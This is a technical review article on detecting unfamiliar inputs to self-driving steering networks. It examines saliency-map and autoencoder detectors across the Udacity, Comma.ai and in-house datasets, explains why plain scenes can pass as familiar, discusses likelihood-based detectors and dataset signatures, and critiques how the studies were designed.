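The average similarity between a map and its rebuilt copy was about 0.7 for the Udacity images and almost 0 for the in-house ones. The detector flagged all 500 in-house images as novel. The paper does not report how many of the 500 Udacity images it flagged, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The paper also does not state whether the 80/20 split kept whole drives apart. If it did not, frames from the same drive appear in both sets, and 0.7 overstates the similarity to expect for a new drive on similar roads.

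Chen and colleagues also compared three versions of the detector. Squared error on the original images separated the two datasets least clearly, squared error on saliency maps did better, and SSIM on saliency maps did best. They conclude that the saliency map is necessary, but they did not test SSIM on the original images, so the comparison doesn't show whether SSIM would have worked well without the map.

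The task was also easy, since one set of images came from Californian roads and the other from an indoor course. The paper gives no figures for the reverse test, in which the in-house images were the familiar data, and describes the results only as comparable.

A harder test used Udacity images with added random noise as the novel data. Squared error could not distinguish the saliency maps of the noisy images from those of the clean images. SSIM separated the two groups, but less clearly than it had separated Udacity images from those of the model car. Chen and colleagues explain that the steering network could still find some lane markings through the noise. A weaker novelty signal may therefore be reasonable, but they did not measure whether the network still steered correctly.

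### What a saliency map can hide

A detector that receives only the saliency map cannot react to anything the map leaves out. This is useful when the map leaves out clouds, but the steering network may also ignore things that matter. Bojarski and colleagues found that a network trained on Udacity's data had learnt to ignore horizontal road markings, because they do not help to predict the steering angle. NVIDIA's network likewise ignored a line of a pedestrian crossing. Drivers brake for such lines, but training only on steering angles does not teach a network to do so. An unfamiliar crossing, or a ball in the road, could therefore leave the map almost unchanged.

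The map does not always leave out new objects. In one image from NVIDIA's test car, it marked a partly hidden construction vehicle, although Bojarski and colleagues believed that the training data contained no such vehicle. The map can also include irrelevant scenery. In a variant of the method that Chi and Mu used, it highlighted the silhouette of a valley.

The calculation also discards the overall strength of the network's response, because it rescales each map to run from 0 to 1. If an unfamiliar scene produced the usual pattern at a tenth of the usual strength, its rescaled map would look the same as usual.

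VisualBackProp also uses only the convolutional layers. Kobayashi and Enomoto (2021) point out in *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* that the later layers, which turn the features into a steering command, have no effect on the map. The Yale steering network has three such layers before its output, so a feature can be bright in the map even if those layers give it almost no weight. Kobayashi and Enomoto also found that in noisy images, a few extreme values can spread through the multiplication and blur the map or overwrite other features.

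A modified version of the method, used on a self-driving wheelchair, rescales the values in every layer and traces the strongest 10% of connections back through the later layers. The new map marked the stop sign where the wheelchair had to halt. A detector that used such maps might capture more of what affects the output, but it would still miss any object that the driving network does not respond to.

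## Can detectors tell Udacity, Comma.ai and the in-house car apart?

Detectors can tell the three datasets apart in most cases. In 2020, Chen and colleagues tested five detectors on all six ordered pairs of the datasets, for 30 results in total. The detector flagged every image from the unfamiliar dataset in 21 of them, none in seven and some in two. The missed changes include ones that any person would notice, such as the move from Californian roads to an indoor course.

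Four of the five detectors are autoencoders of the kinds described above. The fifth is the researchers' own "task-aware" detector, which judges an image by how badly the steering network is likely to do on it. They hoped this would prevent needless alarms and catch images that look familiar but lead to bad steering. For instance, a model trained on sunny roads can steer wrongly on cloudy ones, even though the images look similar.

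### Predicting the steering error

The task-aware detector is a second neural network that takes its input from the steering network. For each image it receives the VisualBackProp saliency map and ten numbers from the steering network's last layer before the output unit, which summarise the angle that the network is about to predict. The detector's output n(x) is an estimate of the absolute steering error:

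n(x) ≈ |y − p(x)|

Here p(x) is the predicted angle for image x and y is the driver's angle. Only the size of the error matters, so a prediction 20 degrees too far left is as wrong as one 20 degrees too far right. During training, the researchers know the driver's angle and can calculate the true error. On a new road they don't know the driver's angle in advance, so they use n(x) as the novelty score.

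The detector needs both the map and the ten numbers because an error can show up as a mismatch between them. In training, a map whose lane edges curve left usually comes with numbers that represent a left turn. If a similar map comes with numbers for a sharp right turn, the detector should predict a large error. In a scene from another dataset, the map itself may look unlike any map from training. The ten numbers also carry information from the later layers, which VisualBackProp leaves out.

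Chen and colleagues train the two networks together, in repeated rounds:

1. Train the steering network for one step on a batch of images.
2. Compute the saliency maps and copy the ten numbers for each image.
3. Train the detector for one step to predict the steering errors on those images.
4. Make slightly altered copies of the images that throw the steering off, and train the detector for another step on the errors that result.

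The steering network does not learn from the altered copies or from the detector's mistakes, so adding the detector does not change steering accuracy.

Training both networks at once gives the detector more errors to learn from, because a half-trained steering network makes many more large errors on its own training images than a finished one. The altered copies add further errors. Unlike the autoencoders, which train only on familiar data, the task-aware detector therefore also trains on examples of failure, although none of them came from another dataset.

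The alarm threshold is again the 99th percentile of the training scores. The researchers add that familiar and novel images scored so far apart that they hardly needed one.

### The six pairs

The four other detectors were a plain autoencoder and a variational autoencoder (VAE), each tested on camera images and on saliency maps. The maps came from the same steering network that the task-aware detector used. The table shows how many of the five detectors flagged all, some or none of the unfamiliar images.

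| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Flagged all | Flagged some | Flagged none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Udacity | In-house | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Udacity | Comma.ai | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| In-house | Udacity | 3 | 1 (39% of images) | 1 |
| In-house | Comma.ai | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Comma.ai | Udacity | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Comma.ai | In-house | 4 | 1 (5% of images) | 0 |

Both partial results came from VAEs. Chen and colleagues conclude only that their detector did as well as the comparison methods on this test, which they describe as a baseline. They consider different datasets "relatively easy to distinguish", but this understates the difficulty, since almost a quarter of the results were complete misses.

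A detector that flags nothing in a whole foreign dataset probably rates those images as more familiar than its own training data. The threshold marks about 1% of the training images as novel, so the detector should also flag about 1% of any new images that are equally familiar. If it were given 500 independent images of this kind, the chance of it flagging none would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%.

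Chen and colleagues confirm this for one of the misses. When they trained the plain autoencoder on Udacity's images, it rebuilt the in-house images with a smaller error than the Udacity images. They attribute this to the in-house scenery being much plainer than Udacity's and so easier to rebuild.

The comparison also leaves out a strong baseline, the detector that Chen and colleagues built in 2019 from saliency maps and structural similarity (SSIM). In 2020 they trained the plain autoencoders with squared error instead, so the table can't show whether the task-aware detector improves on their earlier method. They took the idea for the VAE from a study that used one for a different purpose, to make unfamiliar images more like the training data so that a robot could still act on them.

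### Resemblance between the datasets

Chen and colleagues point out that Comma.ai's images show real roads, as Udacity's do, and have lane markings that look like those on the in-house course. If detectors' results depended only on these similarities, they should have had the most trouble telling Comma.ai from each of the other two datasets, and the least telling Udacity from the in-house data.

Counting both directions, detectors flagged every image in eight of ten results for Udacity and Comma.ai, seven of ten for Comma.ai and the in-house data, and six of ten for Udacity and the in-house data. These differences are too small to rank the pairs with confidence, and they do not show that the least similar pair was the easiest to tell apart.

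The results also depend on which dataset the detector was trained on. All five detectors trained on Comma.ai flagged every Udacity image, while two of the five trained on Udacity flagged no Comma.ai images. Resemblance between two datasets is the same in both directions, so some property of the individual datasets must also matter.

Differences in image complexity may explain these results. A detector trained on complex images may accept plain ones, while one trained on plain images may reject complex ones. If Udacity's images are the most complex, followed by the in-house images and then Comma.ai's views of open highway, this explanation fits five of the six rows reasonably well. The exception is the row for detectors trained on the in-house data and tested on Udacity. One of them missed every image and another missed 61%, although Udacity's scenes are clearly more complex. The researchers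 compare the complexity of only Udacity and the in-house data, so Comma.ai's place in the order is a guess.

When the familiar data came from Comma.ai, the VAE flagged every in-house image when given camera images, but only 5% when given saliency maps. The maps were supposed to remove only irrelevant scenery, but here they removed most of what the VAE needed. Lane markings may be the reason, since the two datasets share them and a steering network's saliency maps tend to keep them. But the plain autoencoder flagged every in-house image from the same kind of map, so lane markings cannot be the whole explanation.

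### Small changes to familiar images

Chen and colleagues were more interested in images that look familiar but cause errors. They made changes to images from the training data that a person would not notice but that were chosen to disturb the steering network. In one example, the network's prediction went from a correct 0 degrees to 26 degrees.

As the alterations became stronger, both the steering error and the task-aware detector's score rose. Autoencoders using camera images could not separate altered images from the originals. Saliency maps helped, but the scores of the two groups still overlapped considerably.

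The researchers also removed parts of their detector one at a time to find out which ones mattered. One version received the camera image instead of the saliency map, and another was trained without the altered copies. For a third, they trained the steering network first and the detector afterwards. The complete detector separated altered images from originals better than any of these versions, but on images from other datasets most of the versions did equally well. The three-dataset test therefore gives little support for any particular part of the design, even though it uses the most data from outside the training set of any part of the study.

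The test on altered images favours the task-aware detector, because it was trained on alterations of the same kind, while the autoencoders were trained only on normal images. The result shows that a detector can learn to recognise a type of disturbance its designers anticipated, which is useful but easier than recognising one they did not anticipate.

A second test, with brightened images, is fairer in this respect because the training procedure did not include them. The researchers made Udacity images progressively brighter to imitate strong sunlight washing out the view. The steering network's error and the task-aware score both increased with brightness. The autoencoders' reconstruction errors hardly changed, even though a 30% increase in brightness is obvious to the eye.

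Chen and colleagues suggest that squared error is not very sensitive to brightness, but in their 2019 example it rose about as much with added brightness as with noise. That example compared the original image with a brighter version, whereas an autoencoder compares the bright image with its reconstruction of it. If the reconstruction is equally bright, the error stays small.

The graph for this test puts every detector's score on a common relative scale. The task-aware score rises with the error, but the graph doesn't show how many brightened images would cross the alarm threshold. A car might therefore steer noticeably worse in strong sunlight before its detector raised an alarm.

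### Did the alarms match the steering?

The task-aware detector estimates steering error, but the three-dataset test does not compare its estimates with the actual errors. The researchers could have compared them after converting the steering angles from the two road cars and the model car to one scale.

A perfect detection rate is hard to interpret without the comparison. Suppose the 99th percentile of the training scores is 5 degrees. A detector that flags every Udacity image as novel for a model trained on Comma.ai is then predicting an error of more than 5 degrees on each one, including images of straight, clear road. That could be accurate if the steering network produces nonsense on all Udacity images. But if the network steers well on some of them, the detector is raising the needless alarms its designers wanted to avoid, and each one is counted as a success in the table.

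This conflict arises because the paper defines novelty in two ways. An image from another dataset always counts as novel, whatever the steering network does, while an altered image counts as novel because the alteration changes the steering. A detector that predicted steering error perfectly would do well by the second definition but might do badly by the first.

In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang did compare predicted errors with real ones. Like the Yale group, but independently, they trained a second network to predict steering error from VisualBackProp maps. They used 54,000 images from one front camera and counted an error of more than five degrees as unsafe. They made the maps with a weakly trained steering network because an accurate one would provide too few errors to learn from. The table gives the share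 of unsafe errors that the second network caught.

| Steering-wheel angle | From saliency maps | From camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The saliency maps helped considerably on gentle bends but not at all on the sharpest ones. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that the catch rate rises with the angle because the steering network does so badly in sharp turns. A detector could therefore raise its catch rate by predicting a large error whenever the road bends sharply. The paper does not report how often the detector raised an alarm when the steering was good, and it includes no unfamiliar dataset.

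Even so, catching 42 to 68% of the large errors falls far short of the near-perfect separation in most of the Yale results. The studies used different networks and data, but the gap suggests that predicting a particular steering error is much harder than recognising that an image comes from a different dataset.

### How many familiar images would set off an alarm?

A detector that flagged every image would get a perfect result in all six rows of the Yale table. To rule this out, readers need to know what share of familiar images each detector flagged, which Chen and colleagues do not report. That share is probably above the 1% that the threshold allows for training images, because new images from the same source usually have higher scores.

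This matters most for Comma.ai, whose detectors flagged nearly everything. Training on uniform highway footage may help a detector distinguish familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones precisely, or it may set the threshold so low that the detector would also flag the next Comma.ai drive. The table is consistent with both explanations.

The 5% result is equally ambiguous. Flagging 5% of in-house images is a weak but real signal if the VAE flags only 1% of new Comma.ai images, but if it flags 5% of those too, it cannot tell the two datasets apart.

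All-or-nothing results also don't show how close the scores were to the threshold. If all the images in a foreign dataset have similar scores, a slightly different threshold could turn a complete miss into a complete success. The paper gives one result for each combination and does not state how many images were tested or whether the researchers repeated the training. Random differences between training runs could therefore account for some of the pattern in the table.

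A later paper, *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021), describes a detector that controls errors more strictly, with guaranteed limits on both false alarms and misses. The method first trains a robot with a guaranteed level of performance in familiar surroundings. Performance below that level is evidence that the surroundings have changed. Changes that do not affect performance do not set off the alarm.

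The researchers tested the method on a robot that grasps objects and a drone that avoids obstacles, and it needed only a handful of trials to detect a change. That is quick for a robot arm, but each trial is an attempt at the task, and a failed attempt on a public road could be a crash. The Yale detector aims to warn from a single image, before the car acts on it, but it has no such guarantee.

### A new road or a new camera?

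The three datasets differ in camera, car, place and image format, so the detectors could have reacted to any of these differences. The tests did not include a control drive with the same car and camera on a different road or day.

Both public datasets contain separate drives, so the researchers could have trained a detector on some of Comma.ai's videos and tested it on the others. If it flagged the new videos as often as it flagged Udacity's images, it would be of little use, because it would flag every new drive as unfamiliar. If it accepted the new videos, that would show it can handle some change of road and traffic. Its alarms on Udacity's images would then be more informative, although they could still be caused by the camera rather than the scene.

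*Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving* (2023) includes a control of this kind in its test of whether driving at a new speed makes the input unfamiliar to a network that receives several frames at once. The researchers compared the network's internal activity on the training data, new data recorded at the same speed, and new data recorded at a different speed. The new same-speed data shows how much the activity changes merely because the recording is new. They also created artificially fast data by skipping every other frame of the slow recordings. This kept the individual pictures and steering angles the same, so differences between the pictures could not explain the result.

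An equivalent test for the Yale detectors would use footage of the same road from two cameras, or of two roads from the same camera. Without such a test, the table shows that most of the detectors can recognise a change of dataset, but not which differences between the datasets they respond to.

### Has anyone repeated the test?

The three-dataset comparison seems to have no published replication, and an exact one would be difficult. The 2020 paper gives web addresses for the Udacity and Comma.ai data but not for the in-house recordings, which four of the six pairs require. For the other two pairs, researchers would have to guess which clips the Yale group used.

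In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) also monitored a steering network through its saliency maps. They tested the idea in Udacity's driving simulator, where they could observe whether the car left the road. Their program measures how the maps change from one frame to the next, among other measures, and raises an alarm above a threshold chosen to give 5% false alarms in normal driving. Their discussion of related work includes the study by Mohseni and colleagues but not the Yale study.

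The researchers collected 349 failures in two ways. Some occurred in fog, rain, snow or darkness, which the steering network was not trained on. The others occurred in ordinary sunshine, with steering networks that the researchers had damaged on purpose. In the one to three seconds before each failure, the version that tracks changes between maps gave a warning in 99% of cases on average, and a VAE that rebuilt camera images gave one in 86%. For the damaged networks, the figures were 100% and 74%. A detector that receives only the camera image should struggle with these failures, because at first nothing in the scene is unusual.

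Only 44% of the map-based version's warnings were correct, compared with 31% of the VAE's. The results support the idea behind the Yale detector, that a monitor does better with information from inside the steering network. They do not test the detector's specific design, because Stocco and colleagues used a different kind of map and did not train a network to predict steering error. All the driving also took place in one simulator.

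*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025), a recent review, lists 16 methods for monitoring neural networks while they run. None of the 16 used the Udacity or Comma.ai data. The Yale detector is not on the list, possibly only because the review excludes monitors that need data from the training stage. The review concludes that monitors which examine only the input catch obvious anomalies but struggle with subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions. The brightness test fits that conclusion, but the plain autoencoder trained on Udacity does not, because it accepted every image of an indoor model-car course as ordinary Californian road.

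## Why can a new but plain scene pass as familiar?

An autoencoder's reconstruction error depends on how hard an image is to rebuild as well as on how unfamiliar it is. A plain image is easy to rebuild, so its error can be small even if the training data contained nothing like it. This is why the autoencoder that Chen and colleagues trained on Udacity's road images accepted an indoor model-car course as familiar.

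### Difficulty and unfamiliarity

Suppose that pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and that the autoencoder gets each image's average brightness right. The rest of the image is texture, the variation of the pixels around that average. The error is then

error = (1 − share of texture captured) × texture variance

A road image might have a texture variance of 0.0225, so its pixels typically differ from the average by 0.15. If an autoencoder trained on roads captures 60% of this variance, the error is 0.4 × 0.0225 = 0.009. A bare indoor corridor might have a variance of only 0.0025. Even if the autoencoder captures none of it and returns a flat grey picture, the error is just 0.0025, so the detector rates the corridor as more familiar than the road. If the grey also differs from the corridor's average brightness by 0.08, the error rises by 0.08² = 0.0064 to 0.0089, which is still slightly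 below the road's.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove a general version of this for diffusion models, which learn to recover images from noisy copies. For an ideal model at a given noise level,

average error on new images − average error on familiar images = difference in difficulty + mismatch

The difficulty of a set of images is the error that remains even for a model trained on images of that kind. The mismatch is the extra error from using a model trained on a different kind, and it is never negative. If the new images are less difficult than the familiar ones by more than the mismatch, the model has a lower error on the new images.

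The same sum works for the corridor. If an autoencoder trained on corridors also captured 60% of their texture, its error on them would be 0.001. The difference in difficulty is 0.001 − 0.009 = −0.008, and the mismatch is 0.0025 − 0.001 = 0.0015. They add up to −0.0065, the corridor's error minus the road's.

### Why the failure has a direction

If the two kinds of image swap roles, the difference in difficulty changes sign:

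| Training images | Error on roads | Error on corridors |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 0.009 | 0.0025 |
| Corridors | 0.0225 | 0.001 |

If the corridor autoencoder captures none of the road's texture, as the second row assumes, its error on the road is more than 22 times its usual error. Even if it captured 60% of the texture, the error would be nine times the usual one. A detector trained on plain scenes therefore tends to reject varied ones, while a detector trained on varied scenes may accept plain ones.

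Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021) report this effect in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*. They used simulated images of jets, the sprays of particles that follow a collision. Jets from light quarks and gluons light up a few central pixels, while top-quark jets have three prongs and light up more pixels. An autoencoder trained on the simple jets could pick out top-quark jets as novel, but the same design trained on top-quark jets did worse than chance at picking out the simple ones.

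Finke and colleagues trace this partly to poor reconstruction. In one example, after about 100 rounds of training, the autoencoder rebuilt the four brightest pixels well but not most of the dimmer ones, so it never learnt much of the structure that sets top-quark jets apart. Changing the brightness scale and the error measure made the detector work in both directions, though they stress that it is still not a general detector of new physics. They recommend routinely swapping the familiar and novel data when testing. A designer who tests only one direction could mistake a detector of complicated images for a detector of unfamiliar ones.

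More varied training data can also raise the alarm threshold. Suppose a detector trained only on highway frames has a 99th-percentile threshold of 0.004. If city frames with errors of about 0.009 then replace 5% of the training data, the threshold rises to about 0.009, because more than 1% of the training images now have errors that high. The detector should accept such city streets, but it will also accept any other scene with an error below 0.009, including plain scenes unlike anything in the training data. Varied training data, which helped the lane detectors transfer to a new dataset, can therefore make a novelty detector less sensitive.

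### Far from the training data, but easy to rebuild

The simplest autoencoder is linear. It stores a few weighted sums of the pixels and rebuilds the image from weighted sums of those numbers. Each output is the average training image plus a mixture of a few fixed patterns, so all outputs lie in a flat subspace. The reconstruction error measures an image's distance from this subspace, so any image near it can pass, plain or not, even if it is far from every training image.

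Suppose each training image has only two pixels, which are nearly equal and have a brightness between 0.4 and 0.6. The best linear autoencoder that stores one number per image stores the average of the two pixels and reconstructs both pixels with that value.

| Image | Rebuilt copy | Error |
|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.55), from the training data | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.0025 |
| (0.95, 0.95), brighter than any training image | (0.95, 0.95) | 0 |

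The overexposed image is far from all the training data but has zero reconstruction error. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that for linear autoencoders in general, a point can move outwards from the edge of the training data, within the subspace, and get arbitrarily far from every training example while its error stays at zero. Camera pixel values are limited to between 0 and 1, so real images can move only a limited distance, but the overexposed image shows that this may be far enough for a new scene to pass as familiar.

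Most autoencoders are nonlinear, but many behave like linear ones outside the range of their training data. They use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Outside that range, no further units switch on or off, so the network becomes linear. In tests on two-dimensional data, Bouman and Heskes found areas of near-perfect reconstruction well away from the training points. Units whose output levels off for large positive and negative inputs reduced the problem, but a network built from them still had low errors in a gap between two clusters.

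Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, compressing each image to two numbers. They then decoded points across this two-number space and looked for images that the autoencoder could rebuild well. One image resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while every training image had an error of at least 8.47. (These errors are apparently sums over the pixels, since an average could not exceed 1.) The autoencoder's own decoder produced this image, so the result shows that such images exist, but not that a camera would often capture them. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, found that real handwriting can also pass as familiar, with some unfamiliar digits having lower errors than at least 48% of the familiar test images.

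The fault is hard to rule out by testing. Bouman and Heskes report that it depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and that the low-error regions sometimes vanished after one round of training and returned after the next. They advise designers to search for such images before relying on a detector.

### The same fault in models that assign probabilities

Another kind of detector learns how probable each image is under the training data and flags improbable ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with several kinds of model. The table gives results for one of them, Glow, in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher probability.

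| Training data | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

The model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Images of a single colour got the best score, at 0.589. Again, the failure occurred in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10 images.

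A simple model that fits the same bell curve to every pixel shows why this happens:

−log p(x) = constant + Σ (x[k] − m[k])² / 2σ²

Here m[k] is the average value of pixel k in the training data and σ² is the variance. The closer an image is to the average, the higher its probability, even if no training image is that close. Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN has roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but 11 to 21% less variance, depending on the colour channel. When they moved the pixels of either dataset towards mid-grey, its probability rose. Their mathematical explanation is approximate and applies to a simplified version of Glow. However, the fault also appeared in the full version and in two other kinds of model, and averaging five Glow models did not remove it.

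In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) linked the fault to image complexity, which they measured as each image's file size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and log-probability was between −0.90 and −0.96, so the probability depended mostly on how simple an image was.

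### Evidence from driving images

*Novel Scenario Detection in Road Traffic Images* (Kratz, 2019), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, tests three detection methods on simulated and real driving scenes. One set of familiar data is a single simulated drive on a sunny highway, with fog and a city as the novel scenes. The other comes from five real videos of sunny highways and countryside, with rain and city centres as the novel scenes.

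The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random novel image as more novel than a random familiar one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score near 0 means the detector ranks almost every pair in the wrong order. The first two rows use reconstruction error. The third uses a network trained to place familiar images close to a central point, and scores novelty by distance from that point. The fourth uses an estimated probability.

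| Novelty score | Simulated fog | Simulated city | Real rain | Real city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, autoencoder A | 0.330 | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.705 |
| Error, autoencoder B | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.748 | 0.948 |
| Distance from centre | 0.977 | 0.992 | 0.807 | 0.781 |
| Estimated probability | 0.955 | 0.021 | 0.427 | 0.385 |

Autoencoder A's results fit the complexity explanation well. Fog hides detail, and the autoencoder mostly rebuilt foggy images better than familiar ones, while it made large errors on the busier city images. But autoencoder B detected the fog, so a plainer scene does not always pass as familiar. Complexity alone also cannot explain the estimated probability, which made the busy city look more familiar than the highway. Kratz concludes that relying on this method would be unsafe, because it correctly scored one kind of novelty above the familiar images but wrongly scored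 another below them.

Most scores were lower on the real roads. The distance score, for example, fell from 0.977 and 0.992 to about 0.8. More varied training data may be one reason, but real images also differ from simulated ones in other ways, and rain changes images differently from fog. The real-road scores may be too high, because Kratz randomly split frames from the same five videos between training and testing. Kratz left out a third dataset, Berkeley DeepDrive, after early trials suggested that it would be even harder. It contains 100,000 separate drives, compared with 74 in the full collection of real videos.

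### What the remedies can and cannot fix

One simple remedy is to flag images with unusually low scores as well as those with unusually high ones. Serrà and colleagues tried this with Glow's probabilities after training on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.998 for handwritten digits and 0.845 for house numbers, but only 0.458 for CelebA, a set of face images whose complexity is closer to CIFAR-10's. In a car, a lower limit might also set off alarms on familiar but plain stretches, such as an empty highway.

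Serrà and colleagues instead subtract the compressed file size:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the file size and both terms are in bits per pixel value. A high S means that the model describes the image poorly compared with a general-purpose compressor. For example, suppose a familiar photograph needs 3.4 bits under the model and 4.5 when compressed, while a house number needs 2.4 and 3.0. The scores are −1.1 and −0.6, so the house number now ranks as more novel. The table gives the AUROC for two models trained on CIFAR-10, before and after the correction.

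| Unfamiliar images | Glow | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++ | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

The correction works best when the new images are much simpler than the familiar ones. It does little for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but some of their classes overlap with CIFAR-10's, so not all of their images are unfamiliar. The result also depends on the compressor. With Glow trained on clothing, the corrected AUROC for handwritten digits was 0.997 with one compressor, 0.841 with another and 0.493 with a third. The compressor that failed on digits was the best of the three for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10, so a designer could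 not have reliably chosen the right compressor without examples of the novel images. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) describes newer methods that feed file size, probability and other measures into an extra classifier.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replace the compressor with a second model, trained on copies of the familiar data in which random changes have destroyed most of the meaningful structure. This model should learn only the background, such as the share of black pixels. The score is

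log p(x) − log p_background(x)

and low values indicate novelty. The AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against handwritten digits, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. On DNA from unfamiliar bacteria, it rose only from 0.626 to 0.755.

The method needs a suitable amount of random change, which Ren and colleagues chose using other unfamiliar data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that designers must also work out what counts as background in their data. This would be awkward for driving, where the road surface is repetitive, like background, but essential for steering. *Resultant* (2024) shows that the ratio widens the average gap between familiar and new images only if the background model assigns higher probability to the new images than to the familiar ones. That is likely for a plain new scene, but the correction could narrow the gap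 for a busier one.

Feature-space scores measure how far an image's compressed numbers are from those of the training images. Denouden and colleagues add such a distance, scaled by how much the numbers normally vary, to the reconstruction error. In the two-pixel example, if the stored number averages 0.50 in training with a standard deviation of 0.05, the overexposed image is nine standard deviations away and no longer passes as familiar. But a plain corridor's stored numbers could be close to the average road's, because the autoencoder captures so little of the corridor. Bouman and Heskes found that distances in the compressed space can fail because novel images can fall between groups of familiar ones. Ren and colleagues tested a similar distance on a classifier's features. Its AUROC was 0.942 for telling clothing from digits but 0.525, close to guessing, for bacterial DNA.

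Javid and colleagues combine the reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly features inside the network respond to small changes in the image. Across 12 pairs of datasets, this raised the average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the best earlier method. They have to choose which layer to measure without examples of real novelty, so they pick the one that best separates familiar images from rotated and flipped copies. A new road differs from a familiar one in other ways, so this layer may not be the best one for a car.

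## Why are datasets that look alike often easy to tell apart?

All five Yale detectors trained on Comma.ai's videos flagged every Udacity image as unfamiliar, although both datasets show real roads. One possible cause is a dataset signature, a set of regularities that reveal which dataset an image comes from, whether or not they matter for driving. The lens, the file compression and the choice of roads can all contribute to this signature.

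### Guessing the source of an image

In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros devised a test for dataset signatures called "Name That Dataset". They trained a classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 object-recognition datasets to identify which dataset an image came from. It was right for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for random guessing, and its accuracy was still rising at the largest training set they tried.

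Researchers at Ford applied the test to driving in 2020, in a study that also measured how badly lane detectors transfer between CULane and TuSimple. They trained a classifier on five lane datasets and reported its guesses in a confusion matrix, with one row for each true dataset and one column for each guess. Correct guesses fall on the diagonal. If the five datasets were interchangeable, every cell would hold about 20% of its row. A high figure on the diagonal means the dataset is distinctive, and a high figure elsewhere in the row shows which other dataset its images resemble.

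In *deepPIC*, Jaipuria, Stevo and colleagues (2022) later compared five lane datasets without using the dataset labels. They passed 10,000 images through a network trained to recognise everyday objects and arranged them on a flat map, with similar images close together. TuSimple's images formed a separate group, whereas BDD100K's were scattered among those of the other datasets. This fits the uniformity of TuSimple and the variety of BDD100K, whose footage comes from many contributors. The map doesn't show what share of the images a classifier could trace to their source.

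Dataset signatures also appear in images that show very little of a scene. *A First Look at Dataset Bias in License Plate Recognition* (2022) reports that a classifier could identify the source dataset of Brazilian number-plate images. As in 2011, accuracy kept rising as the researchers added training data.

### Networks do better than people

The datasets of 2011 were small and simple by later standards. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the test with much larger and more diverse web collections. In the main version, a network had to distinguish images from YFCC (Flickr photographs), CC (captioned web images) and DataComp (captioned images from Common Crawl's archive of web pages). After training on a million images from each, the network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

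Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4% accuracy on the same task, even though they could browse as many labelled examples as they liked. The 14 who had worked in computer vision did no better than the rest. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

Liu and He also checked that the method does not find signatures where none exist, by splitting YFCC at random into three datasets. When there were few enough training images, a network could memorise which dataset each one came from, but it scored about 33% on new images, no better than guessing.

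In these collections, when two datasets were hard to tell apart, a network trained on one also did well on the other. Of the 20 ways to choose three of the six collections, only four gave a classification accuracy below 80%, and all four included both DataComp and LAION, which both come from Common Crawl. Liu and He then trained a network on each collection without labels and measured its loss on the others, where lower is better. On DataComp, the network trained on LAION had a loss of 1.787, close to the 1.772 of DataComp's own network, while the one trained on YFCC had a loss of 2.668. The link may be weaker for driving data, because a trace of the camera could make two datasets easy to tell apart without affecting how well a model steers.

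### How weak traces add up

A network can beat people by combining thousands of differences that are too small to see. Suppose that every pixel is slightly brighter on average in one dataset than in another, by 0.02 of its standard deviation. One pixel is then almost useless. But if the pixels vary independently, a classifier can add them up. The total difference grows in proportion to the number of pixels N, while the random variation grows only with √N, so

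separation = 0.02 × √N standard deviations

| Image | Pixels | Separation | Correct guesses between two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single pixel | 1 | 0.02 | 50.4% |
| Yale network's input (160 × 60) | 9,600 | 2.0 | 84% |
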